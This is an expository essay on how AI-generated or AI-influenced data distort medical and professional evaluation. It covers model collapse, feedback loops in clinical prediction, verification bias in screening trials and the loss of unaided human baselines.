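Hospitals normally keep their old records when new ones arrive, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a hospital estimates average tumour size from one batch of real measurements, with an expected squared error of 1. A model then generates four more batches of the same size, one after another, each scattered around the latest estimate as widely as the real measurements were around the true average.

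| Data used for the final estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Newest generated batch only | 5 |
| Real batch and all four generated batches | 1.46 |
| Real batch only | 1 |
| Five real batches | 0.2 |

If each batch replaces the one before, every round adds a full unit of error, and the total grows without limit. If the hospital keeps every batch, the second is half of the data and adds 1/4 of a unit, the third is a third of the data and adds 1/9, and so on. The total stays below 1.65 units however many batches follow.

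*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast for trained models. Collapse occurs when generated data replace the real data, but not when they accumulate alongside them. Collapse here means that the error grows without limit, so a model that avoids it may still fail to improve. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating generated data still leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In the tumour example, the hospital that keeps everything ends with an error of 1.46, whereas five real batches would have reduced it to 0.2.

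Hospitals store data in a way that is closer to accumulation than to He and colleagues' design, but developers don't always train on all of it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, say that retraining on recent patients may be established practice. Developers often retrain when equipment or patients have changed and the old records no longer fit, so they have good reason to leave those records out. But if the recent records are largely AI-written, leaving out the old ones comes closer to replacement.

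Old records also protect less well against a systematic error than against random drift. Suppose the first AI misses the early tumour only because it uses low-resolution images, and a better model could recognise it. The hospital has ten years of labels from before the AI, 85% of them correct for this tumour. It then keeps adding cases at the same yearly rate, but doctors defer to the AI 80% of the time, so only 17% of the new labels are correct. A developer who trains on the whole archive will have mostly correct labels for this tumour for between ten and eleven years after the AI is introduced, or for seven years if doctors always defer.

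Until then, a better model could still correct the error. Afterwards, the developer would have to give the old labels more weight, which requires knowing which labels predate the AI. If the tumour shows up only on a new kind of scanner, the old archive has no examples of it, so giving the old labels more weight would not help.

Warnings about medical records sometimes ignore whether model output replaces the original data or is added to it. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) says that training generative AI on its own output inevitably leads to irreversible collapse, and extends this claim to hospital records. Results from training on model output added to the original data contradict the claim that collapse is inevitable.

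Shih's main example is more plausible as a case of lock-in. A future model reads a cancer scan and correctly reports a spot with unusually high activity, but describes it as normal tissue instead of a growing tumour. Because the activity measurement is right and the prose is fluent, a hurried doctor accepts the report, which then becomes training data. Shih acknowledges that this is a thought experiment and that nobody has yet seen this happen at scale. Shih's proposed remedies include marking AI-assisted entries and keeping a separate store of records that doctors wrote without AI.

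### Better models that keep an old error

A successor can be more accurate overall and still keep an old error. *Data Feedback Loops* shows that retraining a model on data its own outputs have influenced can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, including missing all 20 early tumours, and its successor makes only 50 errors but still misses the same 20 tumours. Patients with early tumours have gained nothing, and their missed diagnoses now make up 40% of the errors instead of 20%. Adam and colleagues warned in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022) that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers work to prevent it, so a hospital can't assume that a newer version is safer for every group of patients.

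Conversely, a model's results can get worse without any feedback loop. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. For most of its first year, about 19 patients had to be screened to find one such case. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was about 22. Someone who saw only the overall figure might have concluded that the model had degraded and retrained it unnecessarily.

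To tell these situations apart, a hospital needs to test successive models on the same cases, group by group, with labels that no AI has influenced. Labels from recent records are unsuitable when deference is high. At 80% deference, a new model that misses all the early tumours would match 83% of those patients' labels, while a model that recognises them all would match only 17%.

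## What outcomes can settle and what only judgment can

Medical outcomes can provide labels that no AI has influenced, without relying on a doctor's judgment. A cancer that a radiologist missed may later form a lump, a blood culture either grows bacteria or doesn't, and a patient's death doesn't depend on how anyone read a scan. These outcomes are the strongest objection to premise 3, that later models need independent judgments and nothing can replace them. If outcomes can label the cases, developers could still learn where the AI goes wrong even when doctors always adopt its answer.

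Outcomes can also be better labels than expert opinions, because they can expose an error that a whole panel shares. A pathologist still has to judge the tissue from a biopsy, but the tissue is evidence that neither the radiologist nor the AI had when reading the scan.

### Cancers found between screenings

Breast screening has a good outcome measure of this kind, the rate of interval cancers. An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a mammogram that looked normal but before the next screening round, which is usually about two years later. A high rate suggests that the screening is missing too much, and counting these cancers doesn't require anyone to re-read a mammogram.

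The Swedish MASAI trial used this measure to test AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results for 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned the women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read it if the score was low and two if it was high. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

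| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group saw the AI's marks, so their readings were not independent of it. This did not invalidate the trial, because if the AI had led them to overlook cancers, many of those cancers would have appeared within two years and raised the count of 82.

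The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse than standard screening. AI-supported screening met that standard, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's statement that AI reduces these cancers by 12% is too strong, because chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers said the study was too small to show that AI-supported screening was better than standard screening.

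The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI probably helped radiologists find some cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two years, or never. AI-assisted reading in Denmark's screening programme increased the share of tumours of a centimetre or less from 36.6% to 44.9%, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A biopsy can confirm that such a tumour is cancer but can't show whether it would ever have harmed the woman.

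These extra cancers raise the measured sensitivity by themselves. With 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4%. Interval cancers are therefore the better test of what screening misses. On that test, AI did at least about as well as two unaided radiologists, while cutting radiologists' reading workload by 44%. For this use of AI, the objection to premise 3 largely succeeds.

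### Waiting for the answer

The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then, many Swedish regions had begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the trial's software, Transpara version 1.7, had a successor.

Delay matters less if hospitals keep the old images. A developer can run a new model on mammograms from years ago and compare its output with what happened to the women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* did this with Transpara in Norway. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. It did not improve on interval cancers, which screening had missed, giving the highest score to 44.5% of them compared with 45.0% for version 1.7. A developer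 who used only the labels available soon after screening would have seen the improvement on the first group but not the lack of improvement on the second.

Part of the explanation may be that many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women who later had interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. The outcome established that all 119 women had cancer, but radiologists had to judge which mammograms should have been read differently.

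Old images also can't show how radiologists will react to a new model's marks, and a new type of scanner has no archive. In both cases, a hospital has to wait for new outcomes or rely on people's judgment in the meantime.

### Cases that nobody checked

Doctors don't biopsy a woman whose mammogram everyone considers normal. Biopsies therefore label only the cases that a person or an AI has flagged, which leads to partial verification bias.

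Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the AI recognises 80 of them. A radiologist also recognises 80%, with errors independent of the AI's, and doctors biopsy any woman whom either flags. Suppose also that 15 of the 20 cancers the AI misses would cause symptoms within two years.

| How the programme learns of cancers | Cancers known | AI's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
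| Biopsies, with a radiologist who reads blind | 96 | 83% |
| Biopsies, with a radiologist who always follows the AI | 80 | 100% |
| The same, plus two years of follow-up | 95 | 84% |

If a radiologist always follows an AI whose true sensitivity is 80%, its measured sensitivity will be 100%, because only the patients it flags are biopsied. This happens even though biopsy is an almost perfect reference standard. Following patients for two years corrects most of this error, without any independent reading, by revealing cases the AI missed. Follow-up works less well for slow diseases, for patients who move away, and for conditions that clear up before anyone notices them.

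Some proposed uses of AI would make follow-up essential. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a proposal from a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations to let the AI read first and send only high-risk scans to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. But the researchers could calculate the 2.7% only because radiologists had read all the scans. Under the proposed system, nobody would look at the scans the AI had cleared, and the cancers it missed would be discovered only as interval cancers.

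### When the prediction decides the treatment

Waiting long enough and checking everyone still does not help if doctors' response to a prediction changes the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical example about ECMO, life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

ECMO is expensive and can cause serious complications, so a hospital does not offer it to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. Because the hospital treats all such patients the same way, its next five years of records contain no survivors among them. A model retrained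 on these records predicts a 0% chance of survival.

All the labels in this example are correct, since the patients did die, but the records don't show what would have happened to them on ECMO. If ECMO improved until a third of these patients could survive with it, the records would look the same and the model's error would persist.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients in this way and appear more accurate as a result. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It gives the treatment only to those whom a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would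 benefit most.

The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy helps only them. The last column uses the usual ranking measure, on which a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | Model's ability to rank patients |
|---|---|---|---|
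| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. The policy also widens the gap between the two groups, which makes the model better at predicting who will survive. A hospital that monitored only how well the model predicted survival would conclude that it was doing well.

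Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the general result for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If a treatment helps everyone and doctors start reserving it for patients with a good prognosis, the model's ranking score can't fall, however accurate the model was to begin with. In simulations, such cases occurred even without extreme treatment effects.

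Checking the predicted percentages would expose the problem at first, because the model would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% would survive. But a developer who saw this mismatch might retrain the model to predict 20%, and the check would then no longer reveal the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose percentages are right both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment.

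Doctors' own predictions can also be self-fulfilling. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and most deaths follow a decision to limit or stop life support. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,391 such patients at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest that more aggressive treatment might have prevented. Their deaths cannot show whether they could have recovered.

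The researchers therefore asked 38 international experts to estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Three or four experts reviewed each case. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, but all the experts reviewing a case did so in only 15.9%. At least one put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases. Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but a model that treats every death as proof of a hopeless prognosis will underestimate some of their chances.

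The study also shows that outcomes can depend on judgment, because the experts had to supply the missing answer and often disagreed. They knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Experts from the hospital that treated the patients gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere. An outside view was useful here for the same reason a blind reading is useful in radiology.

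Outcomes can test a prognosis more fairly when doctors continue treatment. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. Missing eye reflexes are a standard warning sign, but 5 of the 29 patients with good outcomes who were tested had shown this sign during the first week. Nobody with two or more warning signs within two weeks had a good outcome.

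This suggests that careful prognosis can be accurate even when it doesn't bring about the death it predicts. The evidence is limited because the study excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew life support early. But their warning signs were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, which makes it less likely that many would have recovered.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

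A prediction can also lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids. When the treatment works, the blood pressure stays up and the warning looks like a false alarm, so more effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) proves what happens when developers keep retraining on such data, which it calls "naive updating". The first model learns a patient's risk when nobody acts on a score. The second learns the risk when doctors have acted on the first model's score, but the hospital then replaces the first model with it. In one of the paper's examples, a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and the first model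 reveals this. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them are admitted. Developers train the second model on prescriptions from before the doctors acted and outcomes from after, so it underestimates the drug's danger.

Suppose a patient has a 60% risk of emergency admission if nobody intervenes, and that doctors remove a proportion of the risk equal to the score they see. A score of 60% leads them to remove 60% of the risk, which leaves 24%. The second model learns from patients like this one and gives a score of 24%. Doctors now do less, the real risk rises to 46%, and the third model reports that. In general:

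new score = 60% × (1 − old score)

The scores go from 60% to 24%, 46%, 33% and 40%, and eventually settle at 37.5%. Each new model then predicts exactly the risk that results when doctors act on its score, but the patient is worse off than with the first model, which led doctors to reduce the risk to 24%.

If doctors react more sharply, the scores never stabilize. Suppose doctors treat a patient only if the score is at least 50%, and treatment cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. The first model predicts 60%, so doctors treat the patient. The second predicts 20%, so they don't, and the third predicts 60% again. Patients with the same condition would receive treatment under every other version of the model.

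The proof covers any situation in which a higher score leads to more treatment, more treatment lowers the risk, and both change smoothly. One score then always reproduces itself, like the 37.5% above. Whether successive models approach that value depends on how strongly the next score responds to the current one. If, near that value, a one-point rise in the score lowers the next score by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two levels, unless the first score is exactly that value. If the response is weak enough throughout, the scores settle at that value. Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which the developers' methods improve from one version to the next but measured performance gets worse, so a hospital might reject a better model.

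These results assume that developers train only on the latest outcomes and ignore the treatments doctors gave in response to the score. Recording those treatments and including older data would help, as would a holdout set of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. The problem is avoidable, but more outcome data of the same kind won't solve it.

### Outcomes that doctors misread

Even when outcomes contain enough information to expose an AI's error, someone has to notice it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports two online experiments, with 223 participants in total, that tested whether physicians would. Each physician decided, one patient at a time, whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient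 had recovered.

The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
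| **Drug that works equally for all** | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Drug that does nothing** | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness (correct answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the AI look right. Because they gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries under each label would have seen support for the AI. To find the error, physicians had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients. But on average they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare.

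This can't explain the second experiment, in which about 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or what the physician did. The physicians still thought the useless drug worked, and worked better for the patients the AI had picked out. People often overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the AI accounts only for the difference between the ratings for the two groups.

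The task was artificial. The physicians didn't have the patients' medical histories, knew nothing about how the AI worked, and may reasonably have assumed that somebody had tested it. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human colleague, so they don't show that physicians trust AI more than other sources. But they show that feedback on every patient may not be enough to correct a mistaken belief that an AI has suggested.

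A statistician with a table of treatments and recoveries could have found the error in minutes. Replacing doctors' opinions with outcomes therefore still requires someone to analyse the outcomes without assuming the AI is right, though that person doesn't have to be a doctor or look at every case.

### Where experts help define the right answer

For some questions, no later event will reveal the answer. Depression, for example, has no blood test. A doctor diagnoses it by asking about mood, sleep and daily life, then deciding whether the answers meet a definition psychiatrists have agreed on.

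In *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, Tonge and Adams (2026) examined what this means for AI, using the records of 644,387 adults at American community health centres who had filled in a questionnaire on symptoms of depression. Scores range from 0 to 27, and a score of 26 or 27 requires reporting almost every symptom nearly every day. Only 44.5% of the patients who scored that high had a diagnosis of depression from their doctor.

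The researchers then trained similar models on three versions of the label: the doctor's diagnosis, a score of 26 or 27, and agreement between the two. All three models were weak, scoring between 0.62 and 0.64 on the usual ranking measure, but they relied on different facts. An anxiety diagnosis, being recorded as white, being unmarried, smoking and being female mattered most for predicting doctors' diagnoses. Younger age, an anxiety diagnosis, being unmarried and two blood pressure readings mattered most for predicting patients' own reports.

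A model trained on the doctors' diagnoses partly learns whom doctors tend to diagnose. Earlier research cited by Tonge and Adams found that American doctors are less likely to recognise mental health problems in Black patients, and such a model could repeat this. The questionnaire can also mislead, because physical illness can cause tiredness and poor sleep too. Having both sources is useful because they can disagree. If doctors began adopting an AI's suggested diagnoses, the questionnaires would still provide a separate view, as long as patients filled them in before hearing the AI's suggestion.

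Some medical images are borderline, such as the knee X-rays that the Hungarian study's panel could not classify. Doctors could follow those patients to see whose knees got worse, which would help them decide on treatment. But it would not show where mild arthritis begins, because that boundary is a convention. An AI could shift the boundary slightly for every doctor who used it, and no outcome would prove the new boundary wrong.

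In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have millions to search. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), which involved about three million emails, a federal magistrate judge in New York approved the use of software that uses lawyers' decisions to learn which documents are relevant. Under the plan, lawyers would judge a random sample of 2,399 emails, train the software over several rounds, and then check another 2,399 drawn at random from those it had marked irrelevant.

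The final check covers documents that nobody had flagged, so it deals with partial verification. If 24 of the 2,399 turned out to be relevant, then roughly 10,000 of every million documents the software rejected would be relevant too. Waiting for the trial could not provide this figure, because a trial can show that an email was relevant only if someone uses it there, and the rejected emails are never used.

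A later court order, in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation (2018), also protected the independence of the check. An expert was to judge a sample that mixed documents marked relevant, documents marked irrelevant and documents that no person had reviewed, without knowing which were which. The court required this blind reading because the lawyers' judgment was the only available standard.

A sentence can have many correct translations, but developers often test a translation system by measuring how closely its output matches a single professional translation, called the reference. Organisers of translation benchmarks have sometimes discovered that their "human" references were machine translations that someone had edited. Editing corrects the obvious mistakes but tends to keep the machine's wording and sentence structure. If the machine wrote "The meeting was postponed until Monday",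 an editor has no reason to change it, although a translator starting afresh might have written "They put the meeting off until Monday". A system similar to the one that produced the reference will then score higher than an equally good system or human translator with different phrasing.

This is incorporation bias, and it is especially hard to notice in translation because the reference translation has no errors for a reader to find, and no later event will show that a different wording should have been the standard.

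### Can AI be wrong about a consensus it helped to form?

Few professions believe that the right answer in their field is whatever their experts currently agree on. If it were, an AI that shaped the experts' agreement could hardly be wrong. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and psychiatrists today would say that the old consensus was wrong even before the association voted to change the classification. Critics could challenge that consensus because they had evidence and arguments that did not depend on it.

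Facts can still show that a consensus is wrong. Anyone can check whether a case cited in a legal argument exists. A mistranslated dose is wrong even if every translator accepts it, and a psychiatrist has reason to reconsider if a patient stays ill. In law, a further safeguard is the opposing lawyer, who is paid to find weaknesses in the argument. That safeguard would weaken if both sides and the judge relied on the same model and it missed an objection.

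The questions that outcomes cannot settle are matters of interpretation, such as whether an email is relevant enough, a phrase sounds natural, or a precedent applies. A more defensible standard for these questions is what competent people would conclude after considering the case themselves. An AI can be wrong by that standard, but the error will show only if some people consider cases without seeing its answer. Premise 3 is close to true for this part of professional work.

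Comparing blind judgments with AI-assisted ones won't always show which are better. Suppose lawyers working alone mark 60 of 100 borderline documents as relevant, the software marks 40, and lawyers who see the software's answers mark 45. The software has clearly influenced them, but perhaps by pointing out something they had missed. An experimenter could separate persuasion from deference by secretly reversing some of the software's answers. If the lawyers accept the reversed answers just as readily, their agreement with the software is no evidence of which documents are relevant.

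## Losing the unaided human as a point of comparison

With correct labels, evaluators can measure how often an AI is right, but they also need a human baseline to know how well people would have done without it. Even people too inaccurate to make good labellers can provide that baseline. The Thai graders missed 27% of the images with moderate or worse retinal disease, and a health service needs to know that figure when deciding whether to replace them.

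Baselines of unaided human performance go out of date sooner than labels do. A biopsy from 2015 is still the right label for a scan taken that week, but a 2015 test of radiologists measures how that year's radiologists performed with that year's patients and scanners.

### What a baseline is for

The most obvious use of a comparison with unaided humans is to find out whether AI helps. If deaths from sepsis fall from 20% to 17% in the year after a hospital installs an alert system, the alerts may have saved lives, or the patients may have been less ill. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues make this point in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026). Tracking patients after a system goes live can show whether an early benefit seems to last, but without a comparison group it can't show that the AI caused the benefit.

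After every update, a screening programme that has replaced one of its two readers with AI needs to know whether the new version still does at least as well on current patients as the reader it replaced.

A baseline for how well doctors perform without AI also matters when the AI fails. Fosset and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that becomes unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off the alerts for these patients, and standard care resumes until engineers have fixed the model. If doctors using the faulty alerts catch 70% of cases, switching the alerts off helps only if they would catch more than 70% alone.

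Doctors who work with AI may be out of practice without it, so their unaided performance now may differ from their performance before AI was adopted. For example, doctors might have recognised 82% of cases before AI arrived, recognise 88% with it, and recognise only 75% if it broke down tomorrow. The AI improves recognition by 6 percentage points compared with never having adopted it, and by 13 compared with losing it now. A hospital that tested only its present staff would measure the 13-point difference and count their lost skill as a benefit of the AI.

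AI developers often do without a human baseline even when they could measure one. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for models that handle both images and text. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 mentioned a time limit for the people taking the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to give a human baseline or explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible.

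### Developers who would not work without AI

The clearest case of losing the unaided human baseline comes from software development. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. They expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, but it slowed them down. METR (2026) describes its later attempt to repeat the measurement with newer tools.

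The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on their own open-source projects and submitted more than 800 tasks. They described each task in advance, a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long the task took.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
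| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, but METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

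Random assignment can't fix this, because it covers only the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of about 7%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup, and calls the data very weak evidence of how large the speedup is. Besides attachment to AI, it cites its cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off taking part. It also says some developers could not reliably report how long a task had taken, because they ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy.

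The pay cut makes it unclear how much of the baseline higher pay could restore. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, as well as giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would partly solve the problem of developers withholding tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Unaided work will also cost more as AI improves. At $50 an hour, the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $100 and $1,000 respectively.

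Surveys and transcript analysis are cheaper than experiments but much less informative. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. But the programmers in the first experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with an AI agent to estimate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which it treats as a soft upper bound. Companies nevertheless rely on self-reports for serious decisions. The AI developer Anthropic cited a staff survey in a risk report, but when METR reviewed the report in May 2026, it judged that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk.

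Doctors can't hold back patients from a trial as easily as programmers can hold back tasks, but they can use AI when the trial forbids it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance. One expected more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually have no way to get the drug. If AI raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and 30% of the control group secretly uses it, the control group will score 73% and the benefit will look like 7 points instead of 10. Interviewees suggested handing out restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty afterwards so that participants could admit to using AI.

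### A permanent control group

Froomkin and colleagues considered a more drastic way to keep a baseline, dividing the population in two and giving only one group AI-informed care. They call this "likely a non-starter" for anyone convinced that AI is better, because the control group would receive substandard care. They also see no good way to choose the control group's size or duration, since there is no obvious date after which the dangers they describe could be ruled out. Yet they think it is dangerous to rely on doctors to notice an AI's errors, or its failure to improve, when the doctors have nothing to compare it with.

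Detecting small differences requires very large groups. The MASAI trial of breast screening, with about 53,000 women in each group, could not establish whether a 12% difference in interval cancers was real. A trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A permanent control group might eventually reach that number, but the software would probably have changed several times by then.

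The ethical objection depends on what people already know. Research ethics generally allows doctors to assign treatments at random while experts are genuinely uncertain which is better, a condition called equipoise, because nobody is then knowingly giving a patient the worse treatment. In the Thai data, unaided graders would miss about 240 more of every 1,000 patients with moderate or worse retinal disease than the algorithm would, so leaving patients to the graders alone would be hard to justify.

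The decision is harder for breast screening. Withholding AI from some women for a few more years seems defensible, because the MASAI trial left it uncertain whether AI reduces interval cancers, and two radiologists would still read the mammograms of women in the control group. Anyone who believes that the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous would disagree.

Confidence in a tool is not enough to show that it is better, as METR's first group of programmers demonstrated. Even after a good trial, a new scanner, a different group of patients or a rebuilt model can make it uncertain again whether AI is better. By then, doctors and patients may be as unwilling to go without AI as the programmers were, even where a trial would be ethical.

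Some designs don't withhold AI from any patient. Froomkin and colleagues mention that AI companies could employ doctors to shadow the machines and compare diagnoses. If those doctors read each scan without seeing the AI's answer, they would provide a baseline. Patients would also benefit when a shadowing doctor spotted a tumour that the AI had missed, because the hospital would have to act. But shadowing measures only diagnosis, and can't show how patients would fare if unaided doctors ran their care. Froomkin and colleagues also doubt that enough good doctors would choose such work over treating patients.

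A gradual rollout also allows a comparison. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often can't supply a new product to everyone at once. If a health service drew lots to decide which clinics got it first, the clinics still waiting would form a control group at little extra cost, until the last of them received it.

### Comparing one AI with the next

Measuring how people perform without AI may not be worth the trouble. Once everybody works with AI, the practical choice is between one system and another, and unaided performance is only of historical interest. *Cyborg evals* makes this case for software. It compares today's engineers to modern steel, which carries traces of radioactivity from atomic tests, so makers of sensitive instruments salvage older steel from sunken ships. Engineers who depend on AI are slower without it than their predecessors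 were, and the few who never used it are unrepresentative. The essay proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one.

Such comparisons are fairly cheap. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates the cost at about $10,000 per new model, for 50 programming tasks of about an hour each. Fosset and colleagues recommend a similar approach for medicine, with a continuing trial that adds new versions of a model as they appear and removes old ones.

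This is the right test for a hospital choosing between two products, but it can't reveal a fault that both share. In the earlier example of an AI that always misses a certain early tumour, doctors who defer to it 80% of the time recognise 17% of these tumours, and they would do no better with a successor that also misses them. A trial comparing the two versions would find no difference, and only a comparison with unaided doctors, who recognise 85%, would reveal the fault.

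Small changes can also add up unnoticed, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called the "boiling frog" problem. In the earlier example, doctors recognised 82% of cases before AI and 88% with it. If seven updates each lowered the rate with AI by one percentage point, too little for most trials to detect, each version would look about as good as the previous one, but doctors would end up recognising 81% of cases, fewer than before they had AI.

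Unaided work still exists. In 2024, about three in ten non-federal acute care hospitals in the US were not using predictive AI connected to their records, so for them the choice was still between AI and no AI. Rules about dangerous AI also need a fixed point of reference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether those humans have AI. If the humans do have AI, the threshold rises whenever their tools improve.

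### Why old baselines go out of date

A hospital could keep the results of tests from before AI arrived. No AI has influenced them, and they cost nothing to reuse, but they become less relevant as medicine changes.

After unaided radiologists' performance is archived as a baseline, the patients change first. If radiologists find 90% of large tumours and 60% of small ones, they find 81% overall when 70% of the tumours are large. If earlier screening reduces that share to 40%, the same radiologists find 72%. An AI that finds 78% of the newer tumours would look worse than the archived 81%, although it would be better than the radiologists on current patients.

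New equipment can have the opposite effect. Sharper scans may help people as well as machines, so comparing an AI tested on a new scanner with people who used the old one can wrongly attribute the scanner's benefit to the AI.

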